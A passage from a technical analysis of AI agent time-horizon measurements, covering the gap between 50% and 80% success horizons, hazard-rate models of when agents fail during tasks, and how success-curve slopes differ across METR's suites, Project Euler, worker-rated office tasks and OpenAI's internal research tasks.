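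The flat stretch does little to explain the wide gaps between the newest models' 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so both its horizons are above the stretch. If earlier models had a horizon within the stretch and newer ones do not, the true ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon should have fallen.

The reason for the stretch is also unclear. The sample of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes may include too many hard short tasks and easy long ones, or human time may be a weak guide to difficulty in that range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not show.

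Despite the bend, METR's 50% horizons are a good measure of general ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from Model 2 to match METR's log horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Model 2's own horizons agreed with METR's. A straight-line fit uses results from the whole suite, so a local bend hardly affects its ranking of models. But the fit can give the wrong number of minutes for a model near the bend, and rescaling abilities can't supply the missing 80% horizon.

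## What the slope can and cannot say about how agents fail

METR scores each run only at the end, so its success curves show how often a model fails on tasks of a given length, but not when during a task it goes wrong. Several researchers have tried to infer when failures happen from how often they happen. They use survival analysis, the statistics of lifetimes, and count an agent as surviving until it makes a mistake that it never repairs. The hazard is the rate of failure at each point in a task among agents that have not yet failed. It should rise during a task if errors and confusion pile up, and fall if a good start makes the rest easier.

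### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, which is that the hazard never changes. An agent then has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human time, and its success rate on a task of length t is

p = e^(−λt)

where λ is the hazard per minute. Setting p to 50% gives h50 = 0.693/λ, and setting it to 80% gives h80 = 0.223/λ. A stronger model has a smaller λ, but λ cancels in the ratio:

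h80 / h50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon for every model. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. A model that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6.25% of four-hour tasks. On METR's curve with β = 1, the same model would complete 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

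Ord's explanation is that a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. On this account, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of two subtasks has a 25% chance of completing both. If he is right, current agents rarely recover from their mistakes. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six models and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two, but he did not compare the fits formally.

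He based this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about four, which he considered close enough to 3.1 given the noise. Most ratios measured since then are larger, usually between four and seven on METR's tasks and close to ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Exceptions include Zhao's fit for davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, at 2.6, and the ratio of about three in *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from models' results.

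### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

The next simplest curve in survival analysis is the Weibull, which lets the hazard change steadily over a task:

p = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ), so a ratio above 3.1 implies a falling hazard.

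In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao, his shape parameter was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The table shows what these values imply.

| Shape κ | Change in hazard when elapsed time doubles | h50 / h80 | h50 / h99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 3.1 | 69 |
| 0.9 | −7% | 3.5 | 110 |
| 0.6 | −24% | 6.6 | 1,200 |
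| 0.37 | −35% | 21 | 93,000 |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard because every model's shape in these fits was significantly below 1. Most shapes were near 0.6, and they changed little as models improved. Progress came almost entirely from a longer time scale, which lowers the hazard throughout a task. Ord also saw a lasting difference between people and AI agents. If both had the same 50% horizon, people would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

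He expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to that of people, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was ordinary, but Hamilton's estimate of the shape was about the same as for other models. A possible reason is that METR's published gap between the two horizons was too wide, as Zhao's steeper curve for the model suggests.

The data hardly favour one curve over the other. Ord reports that the logistic fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, and METR found that the two predicted unseen task families about equally well. But Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The curves' different tails explain only part of this gap. If a Weibull and a logistic curve have the same 50% and 80% horizons, their 99% horizons differ by a factor that ranges from 1.7 when the Weibull's shape parameter is 0.9 to 3.6 when it is 0.37.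 The rest of the twentyfold gap must come from differences between the fitted curves' 50% or 80% horizons.

### Mixing tasks with different hazards

A curve can look as if the hazard falls even when it is constant within every task, an argument Zhao makes precise. For example, this would happen if, at every length, half of the tasks had a half-life of 15 minutes for some model and the other half had a half-life of four hours.

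| Human time | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | All tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 min | 50% | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 30 min | 25% | 92% | 58% | 20% |
| 45 min | 13% | 88% | 50% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 5% |

The last column is calculated by treating the combined success rates as a single survival curve. Success falls from 73% at 15 minutes to 58% at 30 minutes, so an agent that got through the first 15 minutes seems to have a one-in-five chance of failing in the next 15. By two hours this chance appears to be down to 5%, although it doesn't fall over the course of any individual task. It appears to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind. The horizon ratio for the whole set is 4.5, compared with 3.1 for either kind alone.

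METR's own curve can arise in the same way. Suppose that the hazard λ varies across tasks and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h50. Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives

p = 1 / (1 + t/h50)

which is exactly METR's formula with β = 1. For slopes below 1, the hazards have to vary more widely, but some mix of constant hazards always gives the right curve.

Rising hazards can produce the same curve too. Zhao proves that if each task has a Weibull shape k, and tasks differ in difficulty, any k equal to or above β can produce a logistic curve with slope β. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 could come from tasks with k = 0.8 (falling hazard), k = 1 (constant) or k = 2 (rising). Because k cannot be below β, only a slope above 1 establishes the direction of the hazard, which must then be rising.

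This is the reasoning behind Zhao's quick test of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is 4 or more exactly when β is at most 1. If the ratio is above 4, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. Nine of the ten strongest models on TH1.1 have ratios above 4. On TH1.0, the ratios for GPT-5 and o3 are slightly below 4, which would imply rising hazards.

The threshold of a quarter depends on the curve being exactly logistic. Without that assumption, we can prove only that a mix of constant hazards has a 50% horizon at least 3.1 times its 80% horizon, because mixing can only make the apparent hazard fall. The ratios for GPT-5 (3.5) and o3 (3.7) are above that limit, so they are compatible with constant hazards if the true curve departs a little from the logistic.

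Weibull fits have the same weakness. Zhao simulated tasks whose hazard was constant within each task but differed between tasks, and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord.

Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. He had also raised it as a possible explanation for why people's success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer. If people had a constant hazard rate matching their 50% horizon, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than AI agents at correcting mistakes, or METR's figures may combine stronger and weaker people, with the stronger ones supplying most of the successes on long tasks.

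### What pairs of runs add

Zhao gets more information out of METR's data by comparing runs of the same task. For a task with a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

(e^(−λt))² = e^(−λ × 2t)

This is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. The equality holds for every λ, so it also holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs of a 15-minute task both succeed 58% of the time, and a single run of a 30-minute task succeeds at the same rate. If hazards are constant, the curve for double successes is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted by one doubling towards shorter tasks.

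If each task has a Weibull shape k, the shift is 1/k doublings. The next table gives the results for a success curve with β = 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | k | Shift in doublings | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 43% |

A steeply rising hazard gives a small shift because most tasks are then either easy for the agent or far too hard for it, so repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome. The differences in the last column are small, so it takes many tasks to tell the three cases apart.

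Zhao fits the ordinary curve, moves it sideways until it matches the observed rate of double successes, and resamples task families 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the shift. No model's interval lies entirely above one doubling on either suite. The pairs therefore provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though they don't rule it out for most models. For the strongest models (50% horizons of at least 100 minutes), the intervals are mostly below one doubling, which points to rising hazards.

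| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated shift, in doublings | 0.24–0.45 | 0.36–0.74 |
| Interval below 1, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Interval below 1, pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Interval below 1, only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Interval below 1, only tasks with estimated times | too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

The four-run horizons measured by Merlet Echavarría are also evidence against constant hazards. Constant hazards would make them four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizons, but the measured factor is only about 2.4. Zhao converts the measurements into shifts of 0.61 doublings on TH1.0 and 0.63 on TH1.1. The measurements come from the same METR runs, so they are not independent support.

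The result for TH1.1 is fragile. Across all the models Zhao could test on that suite, the median shift is 0.66 doublings with every task included, 0.78 with only the tasks that have measured human times, and 0.98 with only those that have estimated times. Both parts of the suite give larger shifts than the whole, although the three figures cover slightly different sets of models. Combining the two kinds of task may therefore produce part of the apparent rise in hazard. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the mix of tasks changes with task length, which lowers the measured shift from its true value of 0.5 to 0.32. Errors in the human times could also contribute, but Zhao has not established either explanation.

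### Assumptions behind the rising hazard

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. Agents launched together may share a network fault or a busy server, which makes their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. This agreement makes the shift too small and the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeats the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, started at least an hour apart. Zhao finds no extra agreement within batches compared with between them, but the test would detect a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. On TH1.1, a leftover correlation between 0.26 and 0.65, depending on the model, would be enough to bring the strongest models' estimates back to a constant hazard.

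The method also assumes that the success curve is logistic and that tasks vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is evidence against the first assumption. When Zhao used a flexible falling curve instead, every interval included one doubling, so the evidence for a rising hazard depends on the logistic assumption. Another check is whether sets of three runs imply the same k as pairs, as they should. The two disagree significantly for 5 of 20 models on TH1.1 and 3 of 31 on TH1.0, more than one would expect by chance if the models' results were independent.

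Random errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect, making the shift look larger than it is. Correcting for them with METR's noise estimates lowers the median shift for the strongest models from 0.52 to 0.43 on TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 on TH1.0.

The hardest assumption to accept is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Without it, the shift can't show what happens during a run. Suppose an agent either knows how to do a task from the start or never will, and knows how to do fewer of the long tasks. Repeated runs of the same task always have the same result, the shift is zero, and Zhao's formula gives an extremely steep rise in hazard. But the failures were certain from the first minute, so nothing has built up over time. Zhao accepts that METR's data are consistent both with errors that compound during a task and with difficulty for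 AI that grows faster than human time from one task to the next.

### Agreement at 50%, disagreement at 99%

This dispute barely affects the 50% trend, as Pranay Mahendrakar argues in *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao summarises. The preprint covers three accounts of failure: a constant hazard, steps that become less reliable as a run goes on, and METR's logistic curve. Mahendrakar argues that they describe different levels of the same data. Which one is right does matter, however, for every forecast at high reliability.

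Three curves with the same two-hour 50% horizon show how large the disagreement gets. The last column gives the number of times all of a model's horizons would have to double before it could do one-hour tasks with 99% success.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 39 min | 104 s | 5.1 |
| Logistic, slope of 0.6 per doubling | 24 min | 36 s | 6.7 |
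| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 min | 6 s | 9.2 |

If each doubling takes four months, the constant-hazard curve reaches that point 16 months before the Weibull does. The 80% horizons differ by a factor of only about two. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators measure success rates on individual tasks with repeated attempts and publish the distribution, because the average curve does not show it.

### Testing one task at several lengths

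Measuring how hazards change within a task requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's suites don't include. Zhao suggests cutting a long task into nested versions, each containing the one before, and running every version many times. An eight-hour project might have versions that end after one, two and four hours of human work. If an agent completes the one-hour version 80% of the time, a constant hazard would give success rates of 64% on the two-hour version and 41% on the four-hour version. Lower rates would mean that the hazard rises during the task, and higher rates would mean that it falls. Because all the versions come from one task, differences between tasks could not produce either pattern.

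The later hours of a project may also be harder. To distinguish this from the agent getting worse as it works, the evaluator could start some runs from a correct state at the four-hour mark. If fresh agents fail as often from there as agents that did the first four hours themselves, the work has become harder. Zhao also proposes planting errors in the agent's history to test whether it recovers from mistakes and whether seeing them leads it to make more.

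Studies that only compare short and long tasks are less informative. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success falls from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rises to 52.1% on very long ones. The paper reports that, for most models, the initial drop is steeper than a constant failure rate per step would predict, and attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. But the constant-rate model already assumes that one error ruins the task, so persistence cannot make success fall faster. The slight rise on very long tasks also suggests that the groups differ in more than length.

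*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that the hazard accelerates during a run, but its projections are hard to reconcile with this. From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, it projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.61, only 2% of runs would complete eight steps. In the projections, more than half of all runs fail in the first eight steps and fewer than half of the remaining runs fail in the next 92, so the implied failure rate per step falls steeply.

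The closest existing test is *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), which had language models follow several rules over as many as 400 steps and recorded when each run first went wrong. For one rule, errors became far more frequent after step 200, rising from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on another. Serval counted only steps with no earlier error, so models reacting to their own mistakes cannot explain the increase. However, there were only five late errors per machine, and Serval chose the counting rule after seeing the data.

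In the same experiment, runs of the same task differed widely. Of 20 runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, five failed within 25 steps and six never failed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, only two of 20 runs did either. Pooling runs that fail early with runs that never fail makes the hazard appear to fall, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does. A test with nested versions of one task would therefore need enough runs to distinguish a hazard that changes during a run from one that differs between runs.

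## Slopes measured on other kinds of task

Success curves are about twice as steep on contest problems as on METR's software and research tasks, but on office work that people judge by eye, they are so flat that an 80% horizon is almost meaningless. The table puts the slopes on one scale. The figures for LiveCodeBench, videos and OpenAI's tasks are estimates from published success rates or comparisons, because the sources do not include a slope.

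| Tasks | What counts as success | Slope per doubling | h50 / h80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Euler maths problems | Correct number | 0.8–2.0, median 1.3 | 1.6–3.2, median 2.1 |
| LiveCodeBench programming contests | Correct program | about 1.4 | about 2 |
| METR's suites, models of 2023–2025 | Passing a scoring program | 0.5–0.7 | 4–7 |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | Finished without human help | 0.69 in March 2026, 0.46 in October | 4, then 8 |
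| Questions about videos | Correct answer | 0.15 or less | 600 or more |
| Text-based office tasks | A worker rates the answer usable as it is | 0.08 | about 140,000 |

### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR gathered published scores on nine benchmarks covering science questions, maths contests, competitive programming, computer use and other fields. It fitted the same logistic curve as Kwa and colleagues, but added a floor for lucky guesses, because random guessing on a multiple-choice question with n options is right 1/n of the time.

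When a benchmark reported results by task or by difficulty group, METR chose the 50% horizon and slope that made those results most probable. LiveCodeBench, for example, sorts its programming problems into easy, medium and hard. Many benchmarks report only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, so for those METR assumed its average slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon.

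On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two. It is less accurate when the true slope is far from 0.6 and the score is far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes 30 minutes, and the best score rises from 10% to 90%. The 50% horizon grows from 2.4 minutes to 6.3 hours if the slope is 0.6, but only from 10 minutes to an hour and a half if the slope is 1.4. METR saw this error when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. High scores were converted into very long horizons, which made progress look too fast.

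The same risk applies to METR's figures for computer use. METR estimated that time horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, which test work in a graphical interface or a browser, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. It calls the OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because the benchmark has no breakdown by difficulty, which is needed to fit a slope.

METR published its fitted slopes only as a chart, but a footnote allows a rough estimate for LiveCodeBench. METR assumed that easy problems take a person 8 minutes and hard ones take 40 minutes, or five times as long. It calculated that hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as easy ones for the slope to match that of its own task suite. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of five is 2.3, so the LiveCodeBench slope is about 2.3 times METR's, or 1.4 per doubling. At that slope, the 50% horizon is about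 twice the 80% horizon. The human times are a rule of thumb based on one METR researcher's practice for job interviews, and METR suspects that hard contest problems differ from easy ones in more than length.

Video questions are at the other extreme, with a shallow slope. On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Its log-odds of answering correctly fell by only 0.77 over about five doublings of length, a slope of roughly 0.15. Video-MME was left out of METR's main analysis because this slope was below METR's cutoff of 0.25.

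METR used CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a question depends on, to test whether irrelevant footage in long videos could explain the flat curve. Across all 3,000 questions, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval that included zero. In log-odds, the slope is about 0.03. METR's explanation is that a longer video does not add steps to the question. Video length is also a poor guide to how long a person needs, since a viewer can skip ahead.

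Slopes can also differ between models on the same benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, METR found that human time strongly predicted GPT-4 Turbo's success but hardly predicted that of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its remaining failures may come from wrong answer keys, which are as likely on short questions as on long ones. METR names such label noise as a possible cause of one model's flat curve on this benchmark. As models improved, slopes stayed about the same on LiveCodeBench, on practice problems for the AIME maths contest and on METR's own suite.

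METR did not measure a slope for self-driving. It counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success on a one-hour task, and assumed that Tesla's software fails at a constant rate. That assumption alone sets the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at 3.1.

### Project Euler

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026), a later study, reports both 50% and 80% time horizons for maths problems. It uses 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people write programs to solve mathematical puzzles and submit a single number as the answer. The data include 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of model and settings. Human time for each problem is the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times.

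The table shows eight of the 17 models tested without extra software for planning or retrying. The slopes follow from the published horizons. The last column gives Zhao's horizon ratios for the same models on METR's current suite.

| Model | h50 | h80 | h50 / h80 | Slope per doubling | h50 / h80 on TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 257 min | 81 min | 3.2 | 0.83 | |
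| Claude Opus 4.6 | 203 min | 76 min | 2.7 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 154 min | 78 min | 2.0 | 1.41 | |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 109 min | 44 min | 2.5 | 1.07 | 8.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43 min | 25 min | 1.8 | 1.71 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 min | 16 min | 2.2 | 1.20 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 34 min | 14 min | 2.4 | 1.08 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22 min | 14 min | 1.6 | 2.02 | |

The four models that appear in both datasets have slopes 1.7 to 2.3 times as steep on Project Euler as on METR's tasks. A likely reason is that Project Euler problems resemble one another, so problems of the same length vary less in difficulty than METR's mixture of debugging, security and research tasks. Averaging over five solvers also removes some noise from the human times.

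Two of the three strongest models have the widest gaps, much as on METR's suite. Here too, few tasks are hard enough to test the strongest models. For each of the top three, only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the model's 50% horizon, and the 90% interval for GPT-5.4's 50% horizon runs from 2.7 to 10 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro has similarly few harder problems, but its ratio is a typical 2.0.

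Project Euler records the time from a problem's publication to a correct answer, so people who start late appear slow. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers to limit this effect, then tested other choices. When they used the 50 fastest, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon rose from 4.3 to 107 hours and its 80% horizon rose from 1.35 to 17 hours, which increased the ratio between them from 3.2 to 6.2. For Opus 4.6, the ratio stayed between 2.3 and 3.2 in every version. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, particularly on recent problems.

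Holmes and Schmitt also fitted the exponential curve that follows from a constant hazard, meaning a constant chance of going wrong. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each group's success rate. The line explained a median of 92% of the variation across 22 configurations, and 99% for GPT-5.4. The half-lives from this fit were close to the logistic 50% horizons. For GPT-5.4, the half-life was 4.1 hours and the logistic horizon was 4.3 hours. They read these results as mild support for a constant hazard.

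The 80% horizons are evidence against the exponential curve. For 16 of the 17 models, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is below 3.1, the minimum for any mix of constant hazards. For GLM 5.1, the exponential curve predicts 66% success on 25-minute problems, while the logistic curve predicts 80%. The exponential still explains 97% of the variation between GLM 5.1's groups, but with only six groups, a curve of the wrong shape can fit closely. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop every group in which a model never succeeded, because zero has no logarithm. Those groups would have shown success falling faster than the exponential allows.

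Success on Project Euler therefore falls more steeply than a constant hazard allows, but this does not necessarily mean that models get worse as they work. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a solution usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which there is little work left to get wrong. Problems that take people longer may need ideas that are harder to find.

### Office tasks rated by workers

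*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) measured a far flatter curve on ordinary work. The study took its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those that a language model might speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned each task into a scenario of about 150 words. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

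People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 or higher means a manager would accept the answer without edits, and the main analysis counts this as success. They also estimated how long the task takes, with a median of 2 hours 45 minutes. The dataset has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios.

The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for every tenfold increase in human time, or 0.08 per doubling. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about two percentage points. On the fitted curve for all models together, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is 2.5 seconds.

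Neither horizon is a reliable measure of what the models can do. Ninety-eight per cent of the tasks took between about six minutes and five days, so the 80% horizon is far outside the data and the 50% horizon is near the upper edge. The slope is precise for a survey of this size, but its 95% interval still allows a horizon ratio anywhere from 40,000 to 760,000. METR's rule would exclude the dataset because the slope is only a third of the 0.25 cutoff.

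The curve is also flat within individual job families, so mixing unlike occupations does not explain it. Slopes were significantly negative in half of the 22 families and indistinguishable from zero in the rest. The steepest, in personal care and service, was 0.12 per doubling. Computer and mathematical jobs, which are closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of 0.09. The format of the tasks therefore probably matters more than the field. A METR agent has to produce something that works, often after many dependent steps, while a model in this survey writes one short text that a reader judges acceptable or not.

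Mertens and colleagues also considered whether errors in the workers' time estimates had flattened the curve. They took METR's slope to be 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. This is about half of METR's own figure of 0.6, perhaps because Mertens and colleagues fitted all of METR's models together. In a simulation, the time estimates had to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, and they consider an error that large implausible.

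That test is weaker than it looks because the simulation treats the workers' estimates as the true times and adds errors to them, when the estimates already contain the workers' own errors. This spreads the times out far more than in the real survey. If the total spread stays at its observed size, a median error factor of about 2.4 is enough. METR's expert estimates were off by a median factor of 2.0. With errors of that size, the true slope in the survey would be about 0.15 per doubling and the horizon ratio about 500.

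Errors in the time estimates could explain the whole difference from METR's 0.6 only if 80% of the tasks had actual lengths within a factor of two of the median. That is hard to believe of a survey that covers so many occupations, though a 150-word scenario may not contain a week's work even if the worker says it does. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve. If one in five verdicts were wrong at random, the slope near 50% success would shrink by 40%.

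Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the slope changes over time. When they fitted separate curves for each quarter, the results were close to those of a single slope. When they let the slope of the best models change steadily with release date, it flattened by 0.008 per doubling each year, well within the margin of error. The 95% interval runs from 11% steeper a year to 28% flatter, so a substantial drift remains possible. Model size made a clearer difference. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a slope of 0.10, compared with 0.07 for smaller ones, because the larger models' advantage was greatest on short tasks.

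### How a flat slope changes the spread of automation

The study's title refers to two ways AI could take over work. If the curve is steep, a model does nearly all tasks below a certain length and almost none far above it, and progress raises that length, like a breaking wave moving forward. If the curve is flat, progress raises success on tasks of all lengths together, like a rising tide.

On a curve with METR's slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks, so the range of lengths on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails is fairly narrow. In the labour-market survey, that range includes almost all task lengths. For April 2024, the fitted trend for the best models falls from 67% success on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. By July 2025, those rates had risen to about 77% and 57%.

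Workers would also get different amounts of warning under the two patterns. At the survey's rate of progress, success on tasks of a given length rises from 20% to 80% in almost seven years. With METR's slope, the same rise takes 2.7 years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and a year and a half if it doubles every four months. Mertens and colleagues project that models will complete most of the surveyed tasks with 88–97% success by 2030 if the trend continues, which they regard as an upper bound.

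Measured in task length, however, progress in the survey looks faster than in METR's data. The task length that the best models complete at any success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The doubling is this fast because the success curve is nearly flat, so a slight rise in the curve greatly increases the length at which it crosses a given rate. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon only every 18 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

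### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's internal data are closer to METR's tasks in subject, but they come from real work. OpenAI published the first figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they showed success by task length for each month from January to July. An update in November revised the method and extended the series. Naam derives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes from these data, and one of nine minutes from a similar chart by Google DeepMind.

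The 16-minute figure is Naam's, and it is longer than OpenAI's data imply because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The headline findings in OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, give success rates for ranges of task length but no 50% or 80% horizon. Two neighbouring ranges are still enough to estimate a rough slope, because tasks of four to eight hours are one doubling longer than tasks of two to four hours.

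| 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Slope per doubling | Implied h50 | Implied h80 | h50 / h80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 23% | 13% | 0.69 | 51 min | 13 min | 4.0 |
| October | 46% | 35% | 0.46 | 133 min | 16 min | 8.1 |

These slopes are close to those on METR's suites, and the curve again seems to flatten. In seven months, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the implied 80% horizon grew only 30%. Rounding of the percentages cannot explain the change in slope, but chance might, since the change would be only about 1.5 standard errors even with 1,000 independent tasks in each range. The October 80% horizon matches Naam's, but the agreement is partly luck, because the October figure comes from extending a straight line more than three doublings below the data, and Naam's figure includes the upward adjustment.

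The curve could also flatten if researchers change which tasks they delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such a change may explain part of the improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes researchers giving agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August. If they delegate long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed, the success rate on long tasks will be higher than it would be on a random sample. METR's suites avoid this problem because their tasks are fixed.

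The kind of work affects success at least as much as its length does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. At the October slope, making a task about 40 times longer would produce the same drop, although some of the difference may come from differences in task length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

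The slope also depends on what OpenAI counts as success. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed human intervention, and that the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Counting assisted successes would at least double the success rate on these tasks compared with counting only unassisted ones. If short tasks need less help, it would also flatten the curve.

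Naam finds that extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure at 80% success. The discrepancy would be the same at 50% only if both curves had the same slope. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon for the extrapolation, as is typical on METR's tasks, and eight times for OpenAI's figure, the 50% horizons differ by a factor of about 20.

### Using METR's slope elsewhere

A slope of 0.6 is a reasonable starting point for varied technical work that a program or a colleague can check. OpenAI's research tasks are the only real work in these studies that resembles METR's tasks, and their slopes are on either side of 0.6. Assuming 0.6 for contest problems would make the 80% horizon less than half as long as it should be. Assuming it for texts that people judge by eye would imply a boundary between short and long tasks that the survey did not find.

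If a model has a two-hour 50% horizon in a new field, its 80% horizon depends on the slope in that field. The 80% horizon is about an hour if the field resembles Project Euler, 24 minutes with METR's average slope, 15 minutes with OpenAI's October slope, and a twentieth of a second with the slope from the labour-market survey. The slope can't be inferred from the 50% horizon alone.

Measuring the slope directly takes fairly little data if the task lengths are far enough apart. With 100 independent tasks of one length and 100 of twice that length, a slope of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the estimate is nearly useless. If the longer tasks are instead 16 times as long, the standard error falls below 0.1.

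## What a changing slope does to growth rates and conversions

The 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate if and only if every new model's success curve has the same slope. If slopes change, a doubling of the horizon also no longer corresponds to a fixed gain in ability.

### Growth at different success levels

Taking logarithms of h80 = h50 / 4^(1/β) gives

ln h80 = ln h50 − ln 4 / β

Differentiating with respect to calendar time turns this into a statement about growth rates:

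growth of ln h80 = growth of ln h50 + (ln 4 / β²) × rate of change of β

With a constant slope the last term is zero. When curves flatten, β falls and the term is negative, so the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. Because β is squared in the denominator, the same fall has a larger effect on a curve that is already flat. A fall of 0.1 a year slows the 80% horizon's growth by 0.2 doublings a year at β = 1 and by almost 0.6 at β = 0.6.

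Over longer periods it is easier to count doublings. The 80% horizon is 2/β doublings below the 50% horizon, so

doublings of h80 = doublings of h50 − 2 × (1/β at the end − 1/β at the start)

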